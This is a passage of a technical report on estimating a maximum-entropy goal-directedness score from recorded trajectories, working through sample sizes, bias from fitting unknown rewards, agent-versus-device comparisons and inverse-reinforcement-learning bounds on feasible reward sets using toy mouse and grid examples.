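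The GD score of Everitt and colleagues also depends on the average return, but linearly. The estimate of GD is therefore unbiased if the observer knows the average returns of a random policy and of the best policy of the same ability. A random mouse gets an estimated GD of 0 on average because good and bad luck cancel out, whereas with MEG both count as evidence of a goal.

### The standard error

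Since MEG changes by β per unit of return, its standard error is about

|β| × (standard deviation of the return) / √n.

The 80% mouse has β = ln 2 = 0.693, and its return of ±1 has a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the estimated score is the product of these divided by √n, or about 0.55/√n. To get an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the observer needs (1.96 × 0.5545/0.05)², or about 473 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. At 473 runs the bias is only 0.001, which is negligible compared with the 0.05 error.

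Hoeffding's inequality gives a stricter guarantee that doesn't rely on a normal approximation. The 738 runs needed to estimate the mouse's frequency to within 0.05 place it between 0.75 and 0.85, where MEG ranges from 0.13 to 0.27. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 in the score, the frequency must be accurate to within 0.033, which takes about 1,650 runs. That is more than 473 because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that returns of ±1 can have, and because the 0.033 margin accounts for the score's steeper rise above 80%.

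The standard error formula fails for a random mouse (β = 0). It gives an error of zero, but the score still varies because of squared terms that the formula ignores. These terms shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so measuring a random mouse takes less data. Forty runs are enough to keep its score below 0.05 with probability 0.96. The formula also fails if the mouse has made no mistakes yet, because the fitted β is then infinite.

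### Detecting a goal and measuring it

Sometimes the observer only wants to know whether the system's behavior is non-random with respect to the goal. Answering that takes much less data than estimating a precise score.

The standard test compares the fitted model with random guessing. For a random system, 2n times the estimated score approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. The observer therefore rejects randomness if the score is above 1.92/n. For the test to detect a goal-directed system with probability 0.8, 2n × MEG has to be about 7.85, so the observer needs about

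n = 3.9/MEG

trajectories. This gives about 20 runs for the 80% mouse and 785 for one that goes towards the cheese 55% of the time. An exact calculation for the 80% mouse confirms the first figure. If the observer watches 20 runs and rejects randomness when the mouse goes the same way relative to the cheese at least 15 times, a random mouse fails the test with probability 0.04 and the 80% mouse with probability 0.80.

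The formula follows from reading MEG as evidence against a random policy. Evidence from independent trajectories adds up, and the test needs a fixed total of about 3.9 nats, so halving the evidence per trajectory doubles the number of trajectories needed. Measuring the score instead requires estimating an average to within ε of its true value. The error of an average shrinks like 1/√n, so the number of trajectories needed grows like 1/ε².

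| Moves towards the cheese | MEG (nats) | Runs to detect the goal | Runs to measure MEG to within a quarter of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 785 | 24,400 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 195 | 6,000 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 20 | 510 |

The last column uses 95% confidence. Detecting a weak goal takes hundreds of runs, and measuring it to within a quarter takes about thirty times as many.

The chi-squared approximation is unreliable for small samples. With ten runs, the threshold is 0.1921. A mouse that goes towards the cheese in eight of them scores 0.1927, just above the threshold, so the test wrongly rejects randomness with probability 0.11 instead of 0.05. An observer with a model of the environment can avoid this error by simulating a random policy many times and taking the threshold from the simulated scores.

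The test can also mislead when steps within a trajectory depend on one another. Suppose a mouse passes ten crumbs in each run and gets +1 for each crumb it takes and −1 for each one it leaves. In each run it takes all ten or leaves all ten, with equal probability. Its expected return is 0, so its MEG for eating crumbs is 0. But the score estimated from ten runs averages 0.53, ten times the average for a mouse that decides about each crumb separately. The chi-squared test rejects randomness unless the mouse takes the crumbs in exactly five of the ten runs, so it rejects randomness with probability 0.75.

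This mouse doesn't act at random, but that isn't evidence that it has a goal concerning crumbs. The hundred recorded choices contain only ten independent decisions. To test whether MEG is 0, the observer should compare the average return with that of a random policy and estimate the standard error from how much the returns vary between trajectories.

### What wind adds to the noise

The observer can fit β by matching the average return or by maximising the average log-likelihood of the actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, describes the two approaches as equivalent. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the approaches are equivalent with unlimited data, but that with a finite sample this is guaranteed only if the starting state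 and all transitions are deterministic.

The reason is that the return depends partly on luck. Suppose a gust of wind carries the mouse to a better square than it could have expected. Its return goes up, although its choice was no better. The gust itself doesn't raise the log-likelihood, which depends only on what the mouse did in each state. Good and bad gusts cancel out on average, but not necessarily in a particular set of recordings.

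For example, suppose the wind reverses the result of the one-step mouse's move in a quarter of runs. The mouse that chooses to move towards the cheese 80% of the time now gets it 65% of the time, and its expected return falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Moving towards the cheese is worth half as much as before, so the best-fitting β doubles to 1.39. The model policy still moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and MEG is still 0.19.

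The noise is much larger, however. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the variance of the return is the sum of one part from the system's actions and another from the dynamics. Here the variance is 0.91, with 0.16 from the mouse's choices and 0.75 from the wind. Since β has also doubled, the standard error from matching returns is 1.32/√n. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence now takes about 2,690 runs, but 473 are still enough if the observer uses the log-likelihood of the moves instead.

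The wind increases the bias by the same factor of 5.7. With 100 runs, matching returns gives a score that is about 0.028 too high on average, compared with 0.005 for the log-likelihood. No policy can expect a return above 0.5 in this wind, but with only ten runs, the 80% mouse's average return is higher than that 26% of the time. No β can match such an average, and the formula gives an infinite score unless the observer caps the average at 0.5.

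The difference is even clearer for an agent that never makes mistakes. In CliffWorld, the windy grid from MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, an optimal agent that always takes the same action in the same square still gets different returns from run to run, and the wind causes all of the variation. The log-likelihood is therefore usually the better choice when the observer has recorded the actions and knows the dynamics. But wind can also make the log-likelihood noisier by carrying the agent into states where its actions are easier or harder to predict.

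### When the dynamics are unknown

So far, the observer could compute soft-optimal policies exactly. If the dynamics are unknown, the observer must also learn them, and errors in its model of them cause errors in the score.

Suppose the observer of the mouse in the wind matches returns but misjudges how often the wind reverses a move. The true rate is 25%. Assuming 20% gives a score of 0.13, and assuming 30% gives 0.32, even if the observer knows the expected return exactly. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires watching about 290 moves and their results. In this one-step problem, an observer who counts the moves can avoid this error, because β absorbs the strength of the wind. In longer problems, the log-likelihood also depends on the dynamics, because the value of a move depends on what can happen afterwards.

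A general bound shows how these errors build up. Let η be the largest error in the probability that the observer's model assigns to any set of next states, over all states and actions. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then for any given β the error in the predictive gain is at most

|β| × (error in the expected return) + |β| η H(H − 1)/2.

The second term arises because an error at one step affects the value of all later steps. With β = 1, ten steps and η = 0.01, this term can reach 0.45 nats in the worst case, though errors in different states may partly cancel.

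The number of states matters again here. If any state can follow any other, learning the next-state probabilities for one state-action pair to within η takes on the order of S/η² observed transitions, and there are S × A state-action pairs. The observer needs fewer transitions if only a few states can follow each action, or if the soft-optimal policies rarely visit some parts of the environment.

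With a simulator, the observer can measure the returns of soft-optimal policies instead of calculating them. The gap between the system's expected return and that of π_β is the gradient of the predictive gain, so for positive β, MEG is the area between these two returns from β = 0 to its best value. For the 80% mouse without wind, this area is 0.6 × 0.693 − 0.223 = 0.19. Each value of β needs its own set of simulated runs, and the observer still has to construct the policies, for instance by training them in the simulator. MacDermott and colleagues mention sampling methods for this, which give only approximate scores.

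Recordings of the system alone may not be enough to determine its MEG. Suppose the cheese is two moves away and the mouse always goes straight to it. If a wrong first move makes the cheese unreachable, both moves are evidence of the goal, and MEG is 2 ln 2, or 1.39. But if a shortcut lets the mouse reach the cheese after a wrong first move, only the second move is evidence, and MEG is 0.69. The mouse never makes a wrong first move, so its recordings are the same in both cases, and the observer has to explore the other side of the grid to learn which score is right.

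## Estimating the score when the goal is unknown

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal has to search for one. MacDermott and colleagues define the score for a class of reward functions as the highest score of any member, so the obvious estimate is the highest score any member gets on the recorded trajectories. The observer then fits both the reward and β to the data, which makes the estimate even higher on average than for a known goal. As before, calculations without a named source are original.

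### How much the search inflates the score

Searching over possible goals does not always raise the score. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the positive, negative and zero values of β for a known goal already cover every case, so the random mouse still scores 0.053 on average after ten runs.

If each combination of cheese position and move has its own reward, the best-fitting model policy matches the mouse's frequencies separately for each cheese position. When the cheese is on each side in five of the ten runs, the random mouse scores 0.116 on average, more than twice its score with a known goal. A surplus of correct moves on one side can cancel a surplus of wrong moves on the other when the goal is known, but with separate rewards both count as evidence of a goal.

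Wilks's theorem, a standard result on comparing models by their likelihood, gives the size of the error more generally. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the observer chooses the weights that maximise the log-likelihood. For a system that acts at random, 2n times the estimated score approaches a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom as n grows. This variable has mean d, so the overfitting bias is about d/(2n). In the mouse example, d is 2 because only the difference between the two moves matters for each position of the cheese, so the bias is about 0.10. The rationality parameter doesn't add to d because it only sets the scale of the weights.

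In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues searched over rewards that depend on the agent's square. The grid has 40 squares, and adding the same amount to the reward of every square doesn't change any policy, so d is at most 39. Their neural network has many more weights, but it can express at most 40 values. Suppose an observer records 100 trajectories of an agent that moves at random. If d is 39, the estimated score averages 39/200, or about 0.2 nats, and it exceeds 0.27 in 5% of cases. The agent that took random actions in 70% of steps scored only 0.10 when its policy was fully known. Reducing the bias to a tenth of that score, 0.01, takes 1,950 trajectories.

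Detecting that the agent has some goal is less demanding. The observer has to set a higher threshold than for a known goal, but the threshold grows more slowly than d because it depends on how much a chi-squared variable varies around its mean. With 39 degrees of freedom, a test with the same error rates as before needs about 14/MEG trajectories instead of 3.9/MEG. For a score of 0.10, that is about 140 trajectories instead of 39, so not knowing which squares matter multiplies the data requirement by about 3.5.

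These figures apply when n is well above d and the search finds the best weights. With too few trajectories, the formula d/(2n) is inaccurate. For example, suppose a system makes one choice between two actions in one of 1,000 equally likely states, with a separate reward for each state and action. Ten runs will usually visit ten different states. With only one recorded choice in each, the rewards can be set to fit every choice perfectly, so the estimated score is ln 2, the maximum, whatever the system does. The formula would give 50 nats.

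### Fitted policies improve faster than estimated scores

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse how quickly a fitted reward improves with more trajectories. In the method they study, min-max IRL, the observer looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best possible behaviour. For a reward r, the shortfall is

max over π [ J_r(π) + causal entropy of π ] − average recorded return under r

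where J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π. They allow any positive weight on the entropy, but it can be 1 here because the observer also fits the scale of the reward. The soft-optimal policy for r achieves the maximum. If the observer knew the system's true expected return and used it in place of the average, the smallest shortfall in the class would be H ln A − MEG.

With a finite sample, luck in the environment makes min-max IRL differ from maximum likelihood, just as it does for matching returns. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for each trajectory, the negative log-likelihood of the actions equals the shortfall plus a term for each random event. That term is the value of the state reached minus the value expected before the event.

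With random transitions, the shortfall is easier to minimize than the negative log-likelihood, but noisier. The shortfall is a convex function of the reward, so if the reward is linear in its weights, any local minimum is also a global one. The negative log-likelihood may not be convex, so a search can get stuck at a reward that isn't the best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a problem with two states, two actions and one recorded trajectory in which the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 for one reward, 1.48 for another and 1.64 halfway between them. They leave open whether any efficient algorithm can avoid both the difficult search and the extra noise.

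At each step, MacDermott and colleagues' search compares the system's average rewards with the model policy's. An observer who runs the search on recorded averages is therefore doing min-max IRL.

The main theorem concerns the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much worse the fitted policy predicts new trajectories than the best policy in the class does. With probability at least 1 − δ, this excess is at most a constant times

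d* ln(1/δ)/n + B² ln²(1/δ)/(λn²)

Here B bounds the size of a trajectory's summed features, and d* is the *effective dimension*, which measures how noisy the recorded averages are compared with how sharply the shortfall curves around its minimum. λ is the smallest such curvature in any direction. Doubling the number of trajectories roughly halves the excess, whereas earlier IRL results guaranteed only that the error shrinks like 1/√n.

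The theorem requires a reward that is linear in d bounded features, with bounded weights. The curvature λ must be positive, so that different weights always produce different behaviour, and n must exceed a threshold that grows as λ shrinks. In a grid, squares that the best-fitting policy seldom reaches make λ small, so the threshold can be high. The theorem doesn't require the data to cover all states or the system to be soft-optimal for any reward in the class.

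For large n, classical theory gives the average excess more precisely as d*/(2n). If the system is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, log-likelihood fitting has an effective dimension of exactly d. For min-max IRL, it is d plus a contribution from the randomness of the environment. For the mouse in the wind, d is 1 and the effective dimension for min-max IRL is 5.7, the factor by which the wind increased the bias. CliffWorld also has wind, so a score computed from the smallest shortfall is more biased there than one computed from the log-likelihood.

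The fitted policy looks better than the best policy by about d/(2n) on the trajectories used for fitting (the bias), and does worse by about the same amount on new trajectories (the excess).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound for estimating the reward weights from n trajectories. Even if the observer already knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood, every method has a squared error of at least a constant times d/n, with probability at least one half, for some reward in that neighbourhood. Directions with more influence on behaviour count for more in this error. The proof constructs at least 8^d rewards that are far enough apart to count as different but too close for n trajectories to distinguish reliably. The constant is only about 0.00014, so the bound shows how the error scales with d and n but gives no practical minimum for n. The bound doesn't apply to the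 goal-directedness score.

The score usually converges more slowly than the fitted policy. Fitting inflates the score by about d/(2n). Averaging the log-likelihood over n trajectories adds a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood across trajectories. This second error would remain even if the observer knew the best reward in the class.

If σ is 1 nat and d is 39, the inflation and the standard error are equal at 380 trajectories, where each is about 0.05. With fewer trajectories, the inflation is larger than the standard error. With 10,000, the inflation is 0.002 and the standard error is 0.01. Random behaviour is again an exception, because σ is zero and the whole error shrinks like 1/n.

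### Rewards that depend on actions

How much the search inflates the score depends on which variables the reward can use. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, given a broad enough class of rewards, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

A result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extends this to random policies. If a policy gives every action a positive probability, and the reward for each action is the logarithm of that probability, then the policy is soft-optimal for this reward with β = 1. Every state has a soft value of zero, so the model agent's choices depend only on the immediate rewards.

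If the reward can depend freely on the state, the action and the time step, the best-fitting model policy is therefore the system's own policy, and

MEG(π) = H ln A − causal entropy of π

The mouse that always goes left now scores 0.69 instead of 0. More data won't correct this, because the mouse is optimal for a reward for going left. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing target variables that exclude the actions.

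To estimate the score, the observer now has to estimate entropy. The plug-in method, which uses the action frequencies in each state, again underestimates it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives an example in which an object moves at random through a simulated grid for 100 steps. The data cover 99 moves, sorted into eight contexts by what was in front of the object and which way it had last moved. Random guessing has a log-likelihood of −137.2 on these moves, and a policy that matches the observed frequencies has −118.4. The plug-in method therefore gives a score of 18.8 nats, the difference between the two, to an object with no goal or habits.

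With four possible moves, each context has three free probabilities, so d is 24 and Wilks's theorem predicts an inflation of about 12 nats. The actual inflation is higher, partly by chance and partly because the counts are small. In one context, for example, the object made the same move all four times.

The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which raises the estimated entropy in each state by (m − 1)/(2N), where N is the number of visits and m is the number of different actions seen there. For the random mouse with separate rewards, the correction lowers the average score after ten runs from 0.116 to 0.022. For the moving object, it removes 9.5 of the 18.8 nats. It changes nothing in the context with four identical moves, where m is 1, although the plug-in estimate is least reliable there.

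For N independent draws from a distribution over k outcomes, the plug-in estimate of the entropy has a worst-case error of order k/N + (ln k)/√N. The best possible methods reduce the first term to k/(N ln k), so they need on the order of k/ln k draws where the plug-in method needs k. In a one-step problem, the causal entropy is the entropy of the state-action pairs minus the entropy of the states, and the observer can estimate both with these methods, with k up to S × A. In longer problems, the steps of a trajectory depend on one another, so these rates don't apply directly.

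An observer can learn something about a policy from fewer runs than there are states by comparing the choices made in the few states that happen to occur twice. With 1,000 equally likely states and 300 runs, about 45 pairs of runs share a state. A system that chooses at random between two actions makes the same choice in about half of these pairs, while a deterministic system does so in all of them. The rate of agreement doesn't determine the entropy, but it separates these two systems long before the observer knows what either does in most states.

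### Held-out trajectories and penalties

As when fitting β alone, the observer can fit the reward on some of the trajectories and score it on the rest. The fitted policy belongs to the class, so its held-out score is at most MEG on average. This holds even if the search stops at a local maximum or no reward in the class describes the system well. Held-out scoring is therefore attractive for neural networks, where d is hard to determine.

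Fitting on half the trajectories and scoring on the other half can hide weak goals. Suppose the agent that takes random actions in 70% of steps has a true score of 0.10, and the observer records 400 trajectories. Fitting 39 weights on half of them lowers the average score on the other half by about 39/400, to roughly 0, so the agent seems random. Fitting and scoring on all 400 gives about 0.15. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The observer divides the trajectories into ten groups, fits on nine and scores on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been scored. Each fit then uses 360 trajectories, and the average score is about 0.05.

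A held-out score can be negative, although MEG cannot. Replacing negative scores with zero removes the guarantee. For a random system, negative scores would no longer offset positive ones, so the average would again be too high.

If d is known and n is large, the observer can instead fit the policy on all trajectories and subtract d/(2n) from the score. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, subtracts d/n because it estimates how well the fitted policy will predict new trajectories, and the best policy would predict them better. For the 400 trajectories above, subtracting d/(2n) gives 0.10 on average and Akaike's rule gives 0.05. The subtraction removes only the bias, so any single estimate can still be too high or too low.

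Another option, which MacDermott and colleagues mention, is to penalise complex reward functions. A simple argument suggests how large the penalty has to be. A model policy whose reward and β are fixed in advance assigns some probability to the recorded actions. For a random system, the ratio of that probability to the probability under random guessing has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the policy beats guessing by x nats or more in total is therefore at most e^−x. For K such policies, the chance that at least one does so is at most Ke^−x. If the observer requires a total gain of ln K + 3 nats, a random system passes less than 5% of the time.

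Suppose the observer of CliffWorld considers only goals of the form "reach this square", with 50 values of β for each of the 40 squares. That makes 2,000 model policies, and with 100 trajectories the threshold is (7.6 + 3)/100, or about 0.11 nats, compared with 0.27 for arbitrary rewards on the same data. The smaller class makes weak goals of this form easier to detect, but the observer may miss a goal that involves several squares. This threshold also doesn't require n to be large compared with d.

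The observer can treat goals unequally by giving each model policy a weight w, where the weights sum to at most 1, and subtracting ln(1/w) nats from that policy's total gain. The remaining gain reaches 3 nats for less than 5% of random systems, even if the list of goals is infinite. If w halves with every bit needed to describe the goal, each bit increases the amount subtracted by 0.69 nats.

The penalty per trajectory, ln(1/w)/n, shrinks to zero as n grows. It helps keep the observer from mistaking chance patterns for goals, but with enough data, a mouse that always goes left will still get the maximum score for wanting to go left. Excluding such goals regardless of the amount of data requires a penalty that doesn't shrink with n, which changes the quantity being measured.

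### Averaging over goals

Orseau and colleagues average the probability of the recorded actions over all candidate goals, rather than choosing a single best goal, and compare the result with the same kind of average over mechanical explanations. They call a system an *agent* when an observer describes it by the function it optimises, and a *device* when an observer describes it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. The same system can be both, and the comparison tests which description predicts it better.

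Call the two averages M_g for agents and M_d for devices. Orseau and colleagues give both descriptions a prior probability of one half, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent | data) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In their experiments, an object moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, with equal prior probability for each. At each step it makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. (A small mistake is therefore as improbable as a serious one, unlike in a soft-optimal policy.) For one goal, the average over ε has a closed form:

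P(actions | goal) = [ product over steps of 1/g_t ] × 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, k) ]

T is the number of steps, and k is the number of steps at which the object made a best move. C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the T steps. If the object made a best move at step t, g_t is the number of best moves available at that step. Otherwise, g_t is the number of other moves available.

Suppose the object heads straight for a balloon for 24 steps and has only one best move at each step. The formula gives 1/25 for that balloon. With four possible balloons, M_g is at least 1/100, so the agent description is at most 4.6 nats long. Random guessing among four moves at each step would need 24 ln 4, or 33.3 nats.

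A device reacts to its context, which consists of what is in front of it and its last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves make 24 contexts, so there are 4^24 deterministic devices, or about 3 × 10^14. To allow for noise, Orseau and colleagues average over all possible action probabilities in each context, which amounts to predicting each action with probability (times taken in this context + 1)/(visits to this context + 4). The estimate starts at 1/4 and improves each time the context recurs.

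They report the negative log-likelihood of several trajectories under both descriptions, where lower is better:

| Behaviour | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Better description, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 19.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 6.9 |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 11.5 |
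| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 25.5 |
| Changes balloon halfway, agent keeps one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 27.7 |
| Changes balloon halfway, agent may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 34.2 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 2.5 |

(For the object that turns at walls, the posterior that Orseau and colleagues report corresponds to a gap of 17.2 nats instead of 25.5, but it also favours the device.)

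The object that switches balloons halfway shows how much the score depends on the class of goals. If an agent has to keep one goal throughout, half of the trajectory looks like a series of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues therefore also let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the agent never switches, this lowers the log-probability of the trajectory by at most ln(t + 1) nats. For this object, allowing switches reverses the conclusion about whether it is goal-directed.

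Averaging differs most from searching for the best fit on the random object. On the same 99 moves, the best-fitting frequencies beat random guessing by 18.8 nats, while the device average does worse than guessing by 4.4 nats. An average gives most of its weight to explanations that fit badly, so it seldom beats guessing by much on random data. By the same argument as for a single model policy, the chance that it beats guessing by x nats or more is at most e^−x.

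This caution makes the score too low when the system does have a goal. If the true goal has prior probability w, averaging lowers the total score by at most ln(1/w) nats compared with knowing the goal. With d continuous weights, the shortfall over n trajectories is roughly (d/2) ln n, depending on the prior. For CliffWorld's 39 weights and 1,000 trajectories, averaging would therefore make the score about 0.13 nats per trajectory too low, whereas maximising would make it only 0.02 too high.

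The posterior becomes decisive faster when the two descriptions make different predictions. If one predicts each step better by c nats on average, the odds in its favour after T steps grow roughly like e^(cT). For the object running in circles, they exceed 200 million to one after 25 steps. The odds grow much more slowly when both descriptions fit, as with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, which an observer can describe about equally simply as reacting to the temperature or as trying to control it.

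The one-step mouse is like the thermostat. The device model has two probabilities of going towards the cheese, one for when the cheese is on the left and one for when it is on the right, while the agent model has a single error rate. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, and all probabilities are equally likely in advance. The odds in favour of the agent model are then 1.8 to 1 after ten runs and only 16 to 1 after a thousand. They grow roughly in proportion to √n, where n is the number of runs, because the agent model's only advantage is having one fewer parameter.

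The posterior also doesn't measure how goal-directed a system is. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 55% of the time has a MEG of 0.005, but over 10,000 runs this adds up to 50 nats of evidence against random movement. If random movement were the only alternative, an observer would become almost certain that the mouse is an agent, however weak its preference for cheese. To measure the degree of goal-directedness, the observer has to divide the log-likelihood gain by the number of trajectories.

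To avoid hand-picking goals and contexts, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every computable device and every computable reward function, with a prior weight of 2^−ℓ for a description of ℓ bits. But the devices then include a program that takes any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding the length of this program to its description, so the evidence for agency can never exceed that fixed length, however long the recordings are. They propose penalising devices for computation time as well. Everything might then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the computation agents use to plan, so they suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice.

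## The set of rewards that fit the behaviour

Searching for the best-fitting goal and averaging over goals both require a model of how a system makes mistakes. Much of the theory of IRL avoids this requirement by assuming that the system makes no mistakes. The observer then keeps every reward function under which the system's policy is optimal, and these functions form the feasible reward set. Researchers know more about the error in estimating this set than about the error in any goal-directedness score, so the set would be useful if it could serve as evidence of a goal. As before, calculations without a named source are original to this report.

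### Computing the set

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The policy is optimal if the system can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. This gives one inequality for each action the policy doesn't take, in each state and at each step.

Suppose a mouse spends two steps in two boxes, E (empty) and C (with cheese). At each step it stays or switches, and the reward r_t depends on the step, the box it is in and its action. Its policy is to switch from E and stay in C. This policy is optimal if

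- r₂(E, switch) ≥ r₂(E, stay)
- r₂(C, stay) ≥ r₂(C, switch)
- r₁(E, switch) + r₂(C, stay) ≥ r₁(E, stay) + r₂(E, switch)
- r₁(C, stay) + r₂(C, stay) ≥ r₁(C, switch) + r₂(E, switch)

A reward function here is a table of eight numbers between −1 and 1, and the feasible set contains every table that satisfies the four inequalities. If the reward depends only on the box, the inequalities reduce to r(C) ≥ r(E), which holds for half of all such rewards.

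Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent formula that generates the members of the set:

r_t(s, a) = V_t(s) − E[V_{t+1}(s′)] − penalty_t(s, a)

V_t(s) is the value of being in state s at step t, and is zero after the last step. The observer can choose any values that keep the rewards between −1 and 1. The penalty is zero for actions that the policy takes and can be any nonnegative number for the others. Let V₂(C) = 1, V₂(E) = 0 and V₁(E) = 1. Switching out of E at the first step then earns 1 − 1 = 0, while staying earns 1 minus the penalty. The immediate reward for staying can therefore be as high as 1, because a mouse that stays gives up the reward in the other box.

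### From samples to an estimated set

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) analyses how errors in the observer's knowledge of the policy and the environment lead to errors in the inferred rewards. The 2023 paper does this for problems with a finite horizon and a generative model. The observer estimates the transition probabilities by counting sampled next states, and the policy by counting sampled actions. The estimated set consists of the rewards that satisfy the conditions for optimality under these estimates.

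To compare it with the true set, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. For each reward function in one set, find the closest one in the other, where the distance between two reward functions is the largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance is the largest such gap, in either direction. They prove that it is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where

ρ = max over s, a and t of (H − t + 1) × [ D_t(s, a) + Σ_s′ |p_t(s′ | s, a) − p̂_t(s′ | s, a)| ]

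The sum is the total error in the estimated next-state probabilities p̂. The term D_t(s, a) is 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the policy ever takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor in front is the number of steps left. For example, if ten steps are left, the total error in the next-state probabilities is 0.01, and the observer makes no error about the policy, then ρ is 0.1 and the distance is at most 0.18.

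This bound does not depend on how often the policy takes an action. An optimal policy takes an action only if no other action is better, so an action's probability affects the feasible set only through whether it is zero.

The earlier paper used a weaker measure of accuracy than the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the reward in either set that is farthest from the other set. The weaker measure checks only whether one fixed reference reward in each set has a close match in the other. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) adapted the earlier analysis to finite horizons with a stricter accuracy requirement, then presented an algorithm that chooses where to sample.

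### How many samples the set requires

Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm with Hausdorff error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs on the order of

H³SA (ln(1/δ) + S) / ε²

calls to the generative model in the hardest problems of a given size. Each call returns one next state and one action of the system. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the policy, so the whole cost comes from learning the environment.

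The factor SA comes from having to learn what each action does in each state. A small error in a transition probability can change the total of up to H later rewards, so the probabilities must be accurate to about ε/H. Estimating a probability to that accuracy takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. If the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, the observer has to learn each step separately, which adds the third factor of H. Otherwise, H² replaces H³.

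The two terms in brackets come from two constructions. In one, every action in some state leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that reaches the good state slightly more often and that the system never takes. The observer has to identify that action to know which rewards make the system's behaviour optimal. Identifying it with failure probability δ takes a number of samples proportional to ln(1/δ).

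In the other construction, an action can lead to any of about S next states. Each action that the system doesn't take makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of distinguishable patterns grows exponentially with S, so the observer has to learn on the order of S bits about every action. The 2021 paper's weaker accuracy measure avoids this requirement, and the number of samples in its uniform-sampling guarantee grows only in proportion to S.

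A simple algorithm matches the lower bound. In every round, it draws one sample for each combination of state, action and step. It then computes an upper confidence bound on each combination's contribution to the error and stops when all these bounds are below ε. Sampling every combination equally is good enough because every part of the environment matters in the hardest problems.

The upper and lower bounds match only up to constants and logarithmic factors, which are large. For 40 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 263,000 calls, while the algorithm's guarantee requires roughly 100 billion. The theory therefore shows how the number of calls needed grows with the size of the problem, but doesn't give a usable estimate for a particular problem.

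An observer who knows the dynamics needs far less data. If the policy is also deterministic, one call for each state and step reveals the whole policy. In this example, the observer therefore knows the feasible set exactly after 480 calls.

### Whether a fitting reward is evidence of a goal

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere. The same is true of any other constant reward, so the feasible set of rewards is never empty, even for a mouse that moves at random. Knowing only that some reward function fits a system's behaviour therefore gives no information about whether the system has a goal.

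Excluding constant rewards doesn't help. A reward can subtract 1 if the mouse's first move ends in the cheese box and add 1 at the second step for being there. This reward isn't constant, but its total is zero whatever the mouse does, so random movement is optimal for it too. Rewards for the system's own actions are also a problem, as they are for MEG.

Feasibility becomes informative if the observer restricts what the reward can depend on, as MacDermott and colleagues do by choosing target variables. Suppose the reward depends only on which box the mouse is in. The mouse that heads for the cheese box fits every reward with r(C) ≥ r(E). A mouse that stays in whichever box it starts in fits only rewards with r(C) = r(E), because switching boxes can't be an improvement from either one. So only the first mouse has a feasible reward that isn't constant. This is weak evidence in such a small environment,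 because the mouse has only four fixed rules to choose from (go to C, go to E, always stay, always switch), and the first two both have such a reward.

Restricting the reward also makes the set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues give an example that can be restated as a mouse choosing between two tunnels, each of which sometimes leads to a warm chamber and sometimes to a cold one. The mouse always takes the first tunnel, which leads to the warm chamber 51% of the time, while the second does so 50% of the time. If the reward depends only on the chamber, the mouse must like the warm chamber at least as much as the cold one. But an observer who estimates 49% instead of 51% would conclude the reverse. The Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reward sets is then at least 1, however small the error that caused the reversal. Even if the second tunnel's probability is known,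 the observer needs about 6,800 trips through the first tunnel to have a 95% chance of estimating its probability as above 50%.

Without the restriction, the estimated and true sets would be close together, because a small bonus for choosing the tunnel could offset the difference. Because the unrestricted set allows such bonuses, we can also learn little about goals from it.

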